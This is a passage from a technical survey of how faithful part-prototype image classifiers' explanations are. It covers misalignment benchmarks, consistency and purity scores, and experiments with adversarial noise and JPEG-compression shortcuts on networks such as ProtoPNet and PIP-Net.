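The same experiment gives an idea of how much of the receptive field matters in practice. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, blackening less than 2 percent of a prototype's own image, in the order given by PRP, removed 80 percent of the similarity on average. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19, it took about 7 percent. Two percent of a photograph is about 1,000 pixels, the same area as the 32-pixel square, so for some models the square may be roughly the right size but in the wrong place. These figures are uncertain because black spots are unlike anything in the training photographs and could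 disturb the network regardless of what they cover.

PRP can be a worse guide than the enlarged map. Carmichael and colleagues ran a test in the opposite direction, which Gautam and colleagues had also used. It starts from a random image and restores the real pixels in the order given by the heat map until the original similarity returns. For a shallow network cut from ResNet-18, this took 96.8 percent of the pixels with the enlarged map and 25.4 percent with PRP. For a deeper network cut from ResNet-50, it took 97.8 percent with the enlarged map and all of them with PRP. The available PRP code supports only ResNet backbones, and Carmichael and colleagues found it too complex and hard-coded to extend easily to others.

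### Changing everything outside the box

Deletion tests check whether the marked pixels matter. A box around a match also implies that the pixels outside it don't, which Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph in the bird dataset, they took the prototype with the highest similarity score and drew a box around the top 10 percent of its enlarged map, twice the share used for the original crop. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's score as much as possible. These changes could not lower the score if the box contained everything that mattered.

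The benchmark reports four quantities, averaged over the photographs:

- Location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where overlap means their shared area divided by their combined area. If a box 50 pixels square moves 10 pixels sideways, the shared area is 2,000 pixels and the combined area 3,000, so the location change is 33 percent.
- Activation change is the fall in the similarity score as a percentage of its original value.
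- Rank change is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake the original one.
- Accuracy change is the fall in the percentage of correct predictions.

Two later papers applied the benchmark to their own designs. Ma and colleagues tested ProtoViT, which draws its boxes from the transformer's small squares without enlarging a map. They tested it because the transformer backbone mixes information from all parts of the image, so a square's vector can still depend on the rest of the picture. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) tested a design that keeps a pretrained backbone fixed and learns a "codebook" of prototypes from the backbone's latent patches. They also tested InfoDisent, an earlier design with a fixed backbone.

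| Model (backbone) | Location change, % | Activation change, % | Rank change | Accuracy before and after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-34) | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4, 68.2 |
| TesNet (ResNet-34) | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6, 75.8 |
| ProtoPool (ResNet-34) | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8, 76.0 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-34) | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5, 70.4 |
| ProtoViT (DeiT-Small) | 21.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 85.4, 82.8 |
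| InfoDisent (vision transformer) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 83.7, 67.2 |
| ProtoQuant (ConvNeXt-Tiny) | 11.7 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 87.9, 86.2 |
| ProtoQuant (DeiT-Small) | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 85.2, 84.9 |

(The ProtoTree row uses the benchmark's own figures. The ProtoViT and ProtoQuant papers both repeat ProtoPNet's numbers in that row, except for location change, which looks like a copying error.)

In the original ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the box could lower the best-matching prototype's score by almost a quarter. The size of the receptive field is probably part of the reason. When Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with VGG-16, which has a narrower receptive field, the activation change fell from 23.7 to 7.0 percent.

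Activation changes are hard to compare between designs, though, because they depend on the similarity formula. Suppose an alteration moves a latent patch from a squared distance of 0.02 to 0.04 from the prototype. ProtoPNet's similarity falls from 3.93 to 3.26, or 17 percent. If the two vectors have length 1, the same movement lowers their cosine from 0.99 to 0.98, or only 1 percent. Sacha and colleagues found that TesNet stayed robust when they removed its special training penalties, and they credited mainly its similarity function. Some of that robustness could come from the scale of the similarity scores. ProtoQuant's score is also hard to compare, because it is a prototype's share of a total across all prototypes, and that share can stay close to 1 while the underlying similarity falls.

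The accuracy figures also need care, because accuracy can fall even when a prototype's box is right. If the box covers a bird's head, altering the wing can still change the prediction, since other prototypes may properly depend on the wing. InfoDisent's accuracy fell by more than 16 percentage points, even though its top prototype lost hardly any activation and that prototype's box hardly moved.

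In ProtoQuant's transformer version, scores and predictions were almost unaffected, but the boxes changed by 20.3 percent. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate methods of visualising activations. This is plausible because the box depends on the entire highest tenth of activations in the map, so it can change when weaker positions change, even if the peak stays the same. Their explanation favours the model, but it would mean that the boxes are an unreliable guide to what the model used.

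Ma and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment can occur in ProtoViT and argue that deep convolutional networks have the same problem. The table supports them, although TesNet's boxes moved less than ProtoViT's.

The benchmark searches for the most damaging alteration. A large change therefore shows that pixels outside the highlighted patch can influence the score, but not that they produced the score in the original photograph. A small change doesn't prove alignment, because the search may have missed a more damaging alteration.

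### Training the model to ignore the surroundings

Sacha and colleagues also tried to reduce the misalignment through training. Their first remedy passes each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, and adds a penalty for the difference between the two activation maps:

alignment penalty = ‖s − s̄‖

Here s is the prototype's activation map for the full image and s̄ is its map for the masked image. The extra pass increases training time by about 40 percent on average. The second remedy, masking augmentation, covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise, so that the network learns not to rely on any particular region. It adds almost no training time.

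With both remedies, ProtoPNet's activation change on the bird photographs fell from 23.7 to 1.7 percent, and its location change fell from 24.0 to 8.5 percent. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was almost the same, at 76.5 percent compared with 76.4. Masking augmentation alone reduced the activation change only to 5.0 percent but raised accuracy to 78.6 percent.

The remedies worked less well in other cases. ProtoPool barely improved, and its boxes still moved by 30 percent with the best settings. ProtoTree lost ten percentage points of accuracy with the largest weight on the alignment penalty, but a smaller weight avoided the loss. On photographs of cars, masking augmentation alone did nothing for ProtoPNet, but adding the penalty cut activation change from 28.4 to 1.3 percent. Anyone who uses these remedies has to repeat the benchmark on the finished model, since the effect on one design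 or dataset doesn't reliably carry over to another.

ProtoQuant needs no such penalty, and its accuracy stays close to that of its fixed backbone, but its explanations are long. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone and 3,000 prototypes, it reached 87.8 percent accuracy on the bird photographs. Limiting each class to its ten most heavily weighted prototypes cut this to 67.2 percent, and fine-tuning the reduced set brought it back to 86.1 percent.

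### Limiting the receptive field

PixPNet, proposed by Carmichael and colleagues, addresses the problem through its architecture. It stops the backbone at an early layer, before the receptive field has spread across the image. It also replaces the enlarged map with an exact calculation of which pixels can influence each latent patch. It then shows a match as the entire receptive field of the best-matching patch. In a heat map, each pixel takes the highest similarity among the latent patches whose receptive fields include it.

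This gives a guarantee that PRP and masking can't offer. Pixels outside the displayed region have no connection to the matched patch, so altering them cannot lower its similarity. (They can still create a stronger match somewhere else, which is how deliberately placed noise can move a match.)

The price depends on how small the region has to be. Carmichael and colleagues trained versions with different backbones on uncropped bird photographs:

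| Backbone and stopping point | Average receptive field, % of image | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100 | 81.8 |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8 | 77.1 |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7 | 76.4 |
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 |
| VGG-11, fourth pooling layer | 8.3 | 72.9 |

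Accuracy falls by 6.4 percentage points when the receptive field shrinks from the whole image to about a tenth of it. The most accurate version has a receptive field of 100 percent, so its guarantee doesn't rule out any part of the image. Versions with small fields can also be too inaccurate to use. One built on the early layers of ResNet-18, with an average field of 15.4 percent, reached only 57.2 percent accuracy. Comparing these versions with one another is safer than comparing them with older models, because PixPNet's settings were chosen using separate validation images, whereas Carmichael and colleagues found that the published ProtoPNet code let accuracy on the test images influence training.

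PixPNet also gives up some apparent resolution. Away from the image's edges, a latent patch in the VGG-13 version depends on a 76-by-76-pixel square, more than five times the area of the old 32-pixel square. If that square contains a bird's head, part of its neck and some leaves, the guarantee doesn't show which of them produced the match. PixPNet's map is still a better guide than the enlarged map of the same network. In the test that restores pixels to a random image, the similarity returned to its original level after 13 percent of the pixels were restored using PixPNet's map, compared with 84 percent using the enlarged map.

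### What misplaced crops do to a gallery

Suppose the ten best matches of a prototype all show an albatross's head because the activation map peaked near the head in each photograph. The latent patches at those positions could have matched because of the bill, the long wings, or the sea, which appears in many albatross photographs. If the wings or the sea caused the matches, the crops consistently show where the activation peaked but not what the model used.

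Carmichael and colleagues measured the percentage of prototypes that consistently landed on one annotated body part, first with the enlarged map and then with their own map, for the same trained networks. The figure rose from 44.1 to 69.5 percent for VGG-16 stopped at its fifth pooling layer, and fell from 53.5 to 47.9 percent for ResNet-50. The prototypes and their similarity scores were the same in both measurements, so the differences came entirely from where each map placed the regions.

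To check whether a crop is enough to produce the match, one can blank out the rest of the photograph, run the image through the network again, and show the new similarity score for the same grid position beside the original score in the gallery. If a score of 6 stays near 6, the crop contains enough to produce the match. If it falls to 1, the original score depended on something outside the crop, or the blank area disturbed the network, and the crop alone can't justify calling the prototype "albatross head". Repeating the check with a blurred or noisy surround helps to tell these two explanations apart.

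## Scoring whether a prototype finds the same part each time

A network with 2,000 prototypes has too many galleries to inspect, and two people can describe the same row of crops differently. If a dataset has labelled parts, a program can check every prototype by looking up which part lies at each match. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a consistency score in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, and papers from 2026 still report it.

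### The consistency score

For one prototype in a network trained on CUB-200-2011, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take all the test photographs of the prototype's own class, about 29 per species.
2. In each one, enlarge the activation map to the size of the photograph, find its highest point and centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels there.
3. Record a 1 for each of the 15 annotated parts whose marked point lies inside the box, and a 0 for each of the others. A box over the head might get a 1 for the beak, the forehead and the left eye.
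4. For each part, average the 1s and 0s over the photographs.
5. Call the prototype consistent if the largest of the 15 averages is at least 0.8.

The network's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that pass.

Suppose a species has 30 test photographs and every part is visible in all of them. The prototype passes if the part that falls inside the box most often does so in at least 24 photographs, an average of 0.8. If that part is the throat, being inside the box in 26 photographs gives an average of 0.87 and the prototype passes, while 23 photographs give 0.77 and it fails.

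Parts are often hidden, though. In their supplementary material, Huang and colleagues explain that they average each part only over the photographs in which it is visible:

average for part i = (photographs with part i inside the box) / (photographs with part i visible)

If the throat is hidden in two of the 30 photographs, a prototype that finds it in 23 scores 23/28, or 0.82, and passes after all. Excluding those two is reasonable, since no prototype can find a hidden throat, but it also means a prototype can pass on a minority of the photographs. If the left wing is visible in only 12 and the box contains it in 10 of them, the prototype passes with 0.83 regardless of what it matched in the other 18. There it may have matched the right wing, which most people would accept, or something that isn't part of the bird, such as a branch.

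The result for a single prototype is also uncertain because it depends on so few photographs. A prototype that would find its part in 70 percent of all photographs of its species has about a 16 percent chance of passing by finding it in at least 24 of 30. The threshold also hides differences between prototypes. Huang and colleagues show two prototypes for the yellow-billed cuckoo. One landed on the head almost every time and had a largest average of 0.97. The other moved between wing, belly and feet, and the paper gives its largest average as 0.33 in one place and 0.13 in another. This second prototype failed, and one with a largest average of 0.79 would have failed too.

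Models that share prototypes between classes need a different rule, because their prototypes don't belong to a single class. Huang and colleagues scored each ProtoTree prototype on the 30 images that activated it most, and each ProtoPool prototype on the class to which the model had assigned it most strongly.

### Results for the early models

Huang and colleagues trained six designs on the bird photographs, each with five backbones (two ResNets, two DenseNets and VGG-19). The table gives each design's lowest and highest results. Deformable ProtoPNet builds its prototypes from several pieces that can shift relative to one another.

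| Model | Consistent prototypes, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 56.5–72.0 | 82.5–86.5 |

Fewer than a third of the original ProtoPNet's prototypes passed, whichever backbone was used. Chen and colleagues took their more favourable examples from galleries of the strongest matches, while the consistency score uses every test photograph of the class. Someone reading a trace may be looking at any of those photographs, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for them.

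The problem also occurs beyond bird pictures. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on PartImageNet, a collection of about 24,000 pictures in 158 categories with labelled parts. Between 10.6 and 27.3 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed, compared with 23.9 to 48.1 percent for TesNet and 34.5 to 55.3 percent for their own model.

They built that model from ProtoPNet in steps, which gives some idea of what makes prototypes more consistent. With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPNet scored 15.1 percent. A revised version scored 52.9 percent, almost the same as TesNet's 53.3. It measured similarity with an inner product, as TesNet does, pushed the prototypes of each class towards right angles to each other, and used shorter vectors. Because these changes were made together, the results don't show which one mattered most. Letting each prototype add points only to its own class raised the score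 to 67.5 percent.

The last step added a penalty intended to preserve the photograph's layout in the network's deep layers, and brought consistency to 70.6 percent. For every pair of grid positions, the penalty compares their cosine similarity in the final feature map with their similarity in an early layer, and discourages differences above 0.1. If the early layer represents a beak and a branch differently, the final layer should too. By Huang and colleagues' measure, the penalty raised the agreement between the two layers from 12.4 to 70.8 percent. Consistency rose by only about 3 percentage points, so a scrambled layout was probably not the main reason that prototypes matched different parts in different images.

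### Whether consistency rises with accuracy

Huang and colleagues also concluded that more accurate part-prototype networks are generally more consistent. They reason that a network will make mistakes if it compares the head in one photograph with the stomach in another. If this relationship were reliable, developers could improve accuracy and expect better explanations as a result.

As evidence, they report that the designs in the table rank in roughly the same order on both measures. Within ProtoPNet, species that the network classifies more accurately also have a larger share of consistent prototypes. ProtoPNet's consistency and accuracy also both increase as it trains.

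All three patterns could appear even if consistency did not improve accuracy. Training improves many properties of a network at once. An unmistakable red head may make a species easy to classify and also make its prototypes more likely to match the same part each time. The designs differ in their similarity formulas and penalties as well as in their consistency.

Other results in the same paper go against the claim. Among the five ProtoPNets, the one with VGG-19 had the largest share of consistent prototypes (31.6 percent) but tied for the lowest accuracy (78.0 percent). The one with ResNet-34 had the smallest share (15.1 percent) but was more accurate (79.2 percent).

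The clearest counterexample comes from combining models. Huang and colleagues added up the class scores of several copies of a network that they had trained separately, using a ResNet-50 backbone that had already learned from a large collection of wildlife photographs:

| Model | Copies | Consistent prototypes, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 1 | 16.4 | 82.2 |
| ProtoTree | 5 | 16.8 | 87.2 |
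| ProtoPool | 1 | 34.6 | 85.5 |
| ProtoPool | 5 | 34.4 | 87.6 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 1 | 56.9 | 87.1 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 5 | 57.0 | 88.5 |

Five ProtoTrees together were as accurate as one copy of Huang and colleagues' model, but less than a third as consistent. Better features made the single ProtoTree 11 percentage points more accurate than one with a ResNet-152 backbone trained on ImageNet, but the two were equally consistent.

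A high accuracy figure can't replace a consistency test, because accuracy and consistency can move in opposite directions. When Huang and colleagues increased the weight of their layout penalty from 0.3 to 0.7, consistency rose by 2.3, 5.4 and 3.4 percentage points with three backbones, while accuracy fell by only 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 points.

### Purity

*PIP Net* measures nearly the same property with a purity test. For each prototype, the test selects the 10 images from any class with the highest similarity scores and takes a patch of 32 by 32 pixels at each match. Purity is the share of those patches that contain the marked point of the same part. If nine of the ten contain the throat, the prototype's purity is 0.9. The network's score is the average purity of all prototypes it uses for at least one class.

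For PartImageNet, where the labels outline whole parts, the same paper changes the rule. It counts every patch in which the prototype's presence score exceeds 0.5, and a patch agrees with a part if the two overlap at all. By that rule the model's average purity was 92 percent. Here are the three procedures side by side:

| | Consistency, birds | Purity, birds | Purity, PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
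| Images | All test images of the prototype's class | 10 strongest matches in any class | Every match with a presence score above 0.5 |
| Region | 72 by 72 pixels | 32 by 32 pixels | Image patch |
| Agreement | Marked point inside | Marked point inside | Overlap with the part's outline |
| Final figure | Percentage of prototypes that reach 0.8 | Average share | Average share |

A network could therefore have a purity of 0.7 and a consistency score of zero if every prototype found its part in 70 percent of the images. A prototype could also find the same part in all ten of its best matches but different parts in the other images.

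Purity also depends on whether left and right versions of a part count as the same part. The bird dataset marks the left and right eye separately, and a photograph from the side usually shows only one of them. If a prototype's top ten patches contain five left eyes and five right eyes, its purity is 0.5 when the two count as different parts and 1.0 when they count as one. Most people would call this a consistent eye prototype, so merging is the sensible choice, but scores computed with merging aren't comparable to scores computed without it.

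On the bird test images, *PIP Net* reports these average purities:

| Model | Backbone | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

(ProtoPShare prunes a ProtoPNet by merging similar prototypes.) Papers usually quote PIP-Net's 0.93, but part of its advantage comes from the backbone. Compared with other ResNet models, PIP-Net still has a considerable lead, 0.65 to 0.46.

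An average can also hide how much purity varies among a network's prototypes. ProtoPNet's standard deviation of 0.22 means that some of its prototypes had purity well above 0.6 and others below 0.3. This matches the sample galleries in the same paper, which include both clear and confusing ProtoPNet prototypes.

PIP-Net learns its prototypes in two stages, and only the second uses class labels. The ConvNeXt version's purity rose from 0.60 after the first stage to 0.93 after the second. This might seem surprising, because class labels did not require the network to distinguish the sun from the dog in the clip-art example. The labels may have sharpened the prototypes. Training may also have discarded the least pure ones, since the finished network used only about 495 of the 768 available.

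### Scores from 2026

Janusz and colleagues found when testing ProtoQuant that the grid's resolution has a large effect on purity. PIP-Net changes its backbone to produce a 26 by 26 grid, so neighbouring positions are less than 9 pixels apart, compared with 32 pixels in the usual 7 by 7 grid. On the coarser grid, a patch of 32 pixels can easily miss a beak just across a cell boundary, even if the prototype responded to the beak.

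With a 7 by 7 grid, PIP-Net's purity was 0.34 instead of 0.93, and ProtoQuant's was 0.47. Comparing these two scores is fairer than using the published 0.93, but the grid was not the only change. The original PIP-Net trained its whole backbone. For the retest, Janusz and colleagues write that they let only the last stage of the backbone adapt, but their table lists the backbone as frozen. That restriction probably caused some of the fall from 0.93, though the results don't show how much. ProtoQuant's scores stay stable when pixels outside the box change, but its purity of 0.47 is about the same as the original ProtoPNet's 0.46.

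Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, also report new consistency scores, for a classifier that has no learned prototype vectors. Instead, each class has five output channels that serve as prototypes. At every position in the grid, the values of all the channels (1,000 for the 200 bird species) sum to 1, so a position that strongly supports one channel can't strongly support another. Each channel's score is its highest value in the grid, and the location of that value is the match shown to the viewer. OPAL predicts the class whose five scores have the largest sum.

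On the bird photographs, 50.5 percent of OPAL's prototypes were consistent. Carretero and colleagues compared this with six other models, using published results where available and computing the rest. The table below also lists the purity figures reported for the same models.

| Model | Consistent prototypes, % | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 0.43 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 0.46 |
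| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 0.36 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 0.93 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | not reported |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | not reported |

The models rank differently on consistency and purity. ProtoPShare ranks last on consistency but scores well above ProtoTree and ProtoPool on purity, and ProtoPNet scores higher than ProtoPool on one measure and lower on the other. PIP-Net's purity is close to perfect, but only half of its prototypes are consistent.

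The choice of images could explain much of this. Purity uses a prototype's ten best matches, whichever images they come from. Consistency uses all the test photographs of one species, and the procedure places a box at the highest point of the activation map even if nothing in the photograph matches the prototype well. A shared prototype for a yellow throat could have perfect purity and still fail on a species whose throat is only sometimes yellow. Differences in backbones may also contribute.

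OPAL ranked second, but its comparison may mix backbones. The figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool are identical to Huang and colleagues' results with ResNet-152, whereas OPAL's accuracy of 85.6 percent in the same experiment matches that of its ConvNeXt-Tiny version. The comparison also omits TesNet, which had scored up to 63.1 percent, and Huang and colleagues' own model, which had scored 62.1 percent with ResNet-152. OPAL's prototypes are therefore more consistent than most in its table, but they don't improve on the best results from 2022.

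LucidPPN, a 2025 design that processes colour separately from shape and texture, has the highest score in the table, at 71.2 percent. Carretero and colleagues suggest that its lead may partly come from its training, which uses part masks produced by another network, PDiscoNet. A mask marks which pixels belong to the same part, which is close to what the consistency score measures. LucidPPN's prototypes do land on the same parts in new photographs, but its score is weaker evidence that a network can learn consistent prototypes from class labels alone. Anyone who wants to use the method also needs a part-discovery network that works on their own images.

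LucidPPN and OPAL are another exception to the rule that more accurate models have more consistent prototypes. LucidPPN was 81.5 percent accurate on the bird photographs, about 4 percentage points below OPAL.

Comparisons within one experiment are the most trustworthy. For example, Carretero and colleagues removed both the competition between channels and the step that keeps only each channel's highest value, and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell from 85.6 to 85.0 percent, while consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 percent. Huang and colleagues' results for different designs with the same backbone are reasonably comparable, apart from the special rule for ProtoTree. Purity scores from different papers are comparable only if the grid, patch size and list of parts match, and a purity of 0.5 has no fixed relation to a consistency score of 50 percent.

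### Prototypes that pass without having one meaning

A 72 by 72 pixel box covers about 10 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph and has five times the area of the purity patch. The photographs are cropped to the bird, so a box can cover most of the head. Seven of the 15 annotated points are on or near the head: the beak, forehead, crown, nape, throat and two eyes.

Suppose a prototype peaks at the beak in half of the photographs and at the nape in the other half. The eye is 25 pixels from the beak and 30 from the nape. The box reaches 36 pixels to each side of its centre, so it always contains the eye, and the prototype passes with an average of 1.0 for the eye even though it never peaks there. A 32-pixel box, which reaches 16 pixels to each side, would never contain the eye, and no part would have an average much above 0.5.

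Repeating the calculation with smaller boxes can show whether prototypes find a specific part or only a region of the bird. If most prototypes pass with 72-pixel boxes but few pass with 32-pixel boxes, they reliably find a region, and a label such as "beak" is too precise. A box fixed at the center of every photograph is also worth scoring, because the center often lies on the bird's body in tightly cropped pictures. If that box passed for many species, the prototypes' scores would be partly due to the cropping.

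Several prototypes can pass by finding the same thing, since the consistency score tests each one separately. If all ten prototypes of a class land on the head, all ten pass, and the trace lists ten rows for what a viewer would call one piece of evidence. Carretero and colleagues measure this overlap separately:

collapse = 1 − (number of different peak positions − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

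If the five prototypes of a class peak at only two grid positions, the collapse is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent. OPAL's average collapse on the bird photographs was 1.7 percent. Without the competition between channels it was 77.3 percent, so most of the prototypes peaked at the same place. Any consistency score should be reported together with the collapse figure.

Even a prototype that finds the same part every time may be responding to that part's colour, shape or texture, and the score can't show which.

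### Prototypes that fail for the wrong reason

*PIP Net* points out that some prototypes with low purity may make perfect sense to a person without matching one particular body part, such as prototypes for anything bright blue, for human skin or for tree leaves. A prototype for yellow feathers might find them on the throat in one photograph and on the belly in the next, and it would fail even if it responded only to yellow feathers. Some of the 68 to 85 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes that failed could be of this kind.

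A person still needs to look at each prototype that fails. The leaf prototype, for example, has one meaning, so calling it inconsistent would be wrong, but it probably shouldn't help to identify a bird. The score doesn't distinguish it from a prototype that finds the wing in some images and the belly or feet in others, even though the two need different fixes.

The score takes the prototype's location from the enlarged activation map, so an incorrect map can also make a sound prototype fail, as Carmichael and colleagues' comparison of two maps suggested. The score therefore depends both on whether the prototype has a consistent meaning and on whether the map puts it in the right place. Calculating the score with two different maps gives some idea of how much each contributes.

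The consistency score counts every prototype equally, so an inconsistent prototype with a weight close to zero lowers it as much as one that determines most predictions. Weighting each prototype by the points it usually adds would make the score more useful to someone reading traces.

### Photographs of other species

The score averages over only the test photographs of the prototype's own class, which are about 0.5 percent of the test set. It therefore leaves out cases such as the three red-cockaded woodpecker prototypes that matched a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. All three could pass with an average of 1.0 and still have matched the bark in that photograph.

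Purity doesn't exclude other species, but its ten strongest matches will often come from the prototype's own class anyway.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a learned concept keeps its meaning across classes. It trains a dictionary of 1,024 visual concepts, without class labels, on top of a frozen vision transformer. The model describes each picture with at most 16 of these concepts and assigns every position to exactly one. Because the concepts belong to no class, a score cannot be averaged over each concept's own class, so the paper uses a retrieval test instead. The test starts from a region that shows a known part, finds the regions in other pictures with the most similar concept descriptions, and checks whether they show the same part, including in other categories.

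On the bird photographs, the closest match was the right part up to 5.9 percentage points more often with DisParQ than with the other label-free methods. DisParQ also stores a part's appearance separately from its identity, so a wheel can have the same concept in two pictures but a different style code in each. The consistency score can't make this distinction. The result doesn't carry over to ProtoPNet and its relatives, because their prototypes are trained with class labels and have to tell similar species apart.

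For those models, a simple extension is to repeat the consistency calculation on test photographs of the species the network most often confuses with the prototype's own. Suppose a prototype for the head of a clay-coloured sparrow finds the head in 27 of 30 photographs of its own species, but in only 12 of 30 photographs of a Brewer's sparrow. The label "head" is right for the clay-coloured sparrow photographs, but in most of the Brewer's sparrow photographs, the points the prototype adds to the clay-coloured sparrow's total come from some other part of the picture.

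## Whether the model's similarity matches human similarity

A trace places a crop from the test photograph beside a prototype's picture and gives the pair a similarity score. The viewer assumes that the network scored the pair highly because of a resemblance that people can also see. Part consistency doesn't show that this assumption is correct, since a prototype could match the head in every photograph because of something in the pixels that no person would notice.

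Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, turned the assumption into a condition that ProtoPNet has to meet:

two image patches look similar to the network ⇔ two image patches look similar to a person

The arrow means "if and only if", so the condition has two parts: a person sees a resemblance whenever the network gives a high similarity (left to right), and the network gives a high similarity whenever a person sees a resemblance (right to left). If either part fails, there is a semantic gap.

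They argue that when people explain such decisions to each other, pointing at two similar parts only works if both people find them similar for the same reasons. If the network's reasons differ from the viewer's, the viewer would have to look for the network's reasons in the latent patches, which nobody can read directly.

For this argument to hold, the network must judge similarity for the same reasons as people, but the condition requires only that it reach the same verdicts. A network that judged by colour could agree with a person who judged by shape on every pair of patches in a dataset, so meeting the condition is necessary but not enough. The condition is also very strict, because similarity comes in degrees and people disagree about it. No network is likely to meet it for every possible image, so in practice it matters how often the network fails and on what kinds of photograph.

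### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

To test the left-to-right direction, Hoffmann and colleagues took a correctly classified bird photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for tiny pixel changes that would move the match somewhere absurd, such as the stomach. The search tries to make this difference as large as possible:

average similarity at the target positions − average similarity at the original positions

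No colour value may change by more than 8/255. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so the limit is 8 levels, or about 3 percent of the range, a change too small for people to see. The search method, projected gradient descent, takes 40 steps of up to 2/255, each in a direction that increases the difference, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The researchers altered only the patches that mattered for the two similarities.

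In one altered photograph, a head prototype matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The network still labelled all the altered photographs correctly, so a viewer would have seen a correct prediction with a nonsensical explanation.

To find out how often this works, the researchers tried to move the five strongest matches in each of 200 correctly classified test photographs. They moved at least one match in 99.5 percent of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0 percent with ResNet-34. This way of counting is generous because moving one match was enough and the new position didn't have to be absurd. Some matches may have moved only to a neighbouring patch.

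Hoffmann and colleagues describe this result as "not overly surprising", because neural networks are known to be sensitive to carefully chosen noise. Similar noise that targeted the labels instead reduced the accuracy of both networks to zero. Such noise doesn't arise by accident, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. But it does show that a patch of belly feathers can have almost the same latent patch as a head while still looking like belly feathers.

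The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that already contain harmful noise. Here it helped, but at a high price:

| Backbone and training | Accuracy, % | Photographs in which a match could be moved, % |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8 | 27.0 |

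Both networks lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy, and the attack still worked in more than a quarter of the photographs.

### Photographs that look alike but score differently

The test of the right-to-left direction is more realistic. JPEG compression makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed all the training photographs of those species to 20 percent quality, and trained ProtoPNets on the compressed and uncompressed photographs together. They then ran each test photograph of the compressed species through the network with and without compression. If the network classified the compressed version correctly, they recorded the prototype that scored highest on it and checked how that prototype scored on the uncompressed version.

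In the published examples, the scores dropped sharply without the compression, although the two versions look the same. The strongest few prototypes also generally differed between the versions, so the two traces would have shown different reasons for labelling the same bird.

The table shows the accuracy of these networks and of others trained with a countermeasure that compresses each training image with probability one half, regardless of species.

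| Backbone | Half the species compressed in the test, % | No compression in the test, % | With countermeasure, half compressed, % | With countermeasure, no compression, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

Without the countermeasure, accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points when the compression was removed. Most of the loss must have been on the species whose photographs had been compressed, because the photographs of the others didn't change. If accuracy on the others was about 80 percent, the networks recognised only about 10 to 20 percent of the uncompressed photographs of the affected species. They had apparently learned to use compression as a clue to which half of the species a bird belonged to. This would also explain why they did better on the partly compressed test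 than ordinary ProtoPNets do on ordinary photographs. The explanations didn't reveal that the networks were using compression, because a crop of a bird's head still looks like a head when the photograph is compressed.

The setup is extreme, because compression coincided perfectly with species and any classifier could have exploited it. Milder versions can easily arise when photographs of different classes come from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where doctors might hope to learn something new from the network's explanations, than about birds, where people can spot a strange explanation. They don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they present their results as a call for caution.

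They also write that the countermeasures reduce accuracy. Adversarial training clearly did, but random compression reduced it only slightly. On uncompressed photographs, the networks trained with random compression came within 2 percentage points of ordinary ProtoPNets with the same backbones. Most of the apparent loss in the table comes from removing a clue that the networks should not have used. The similarity scores also became less erratic, though some of the problem remained. But developers have to know about a disturbance before they can add it to the training data.

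### Whether a match survives noise

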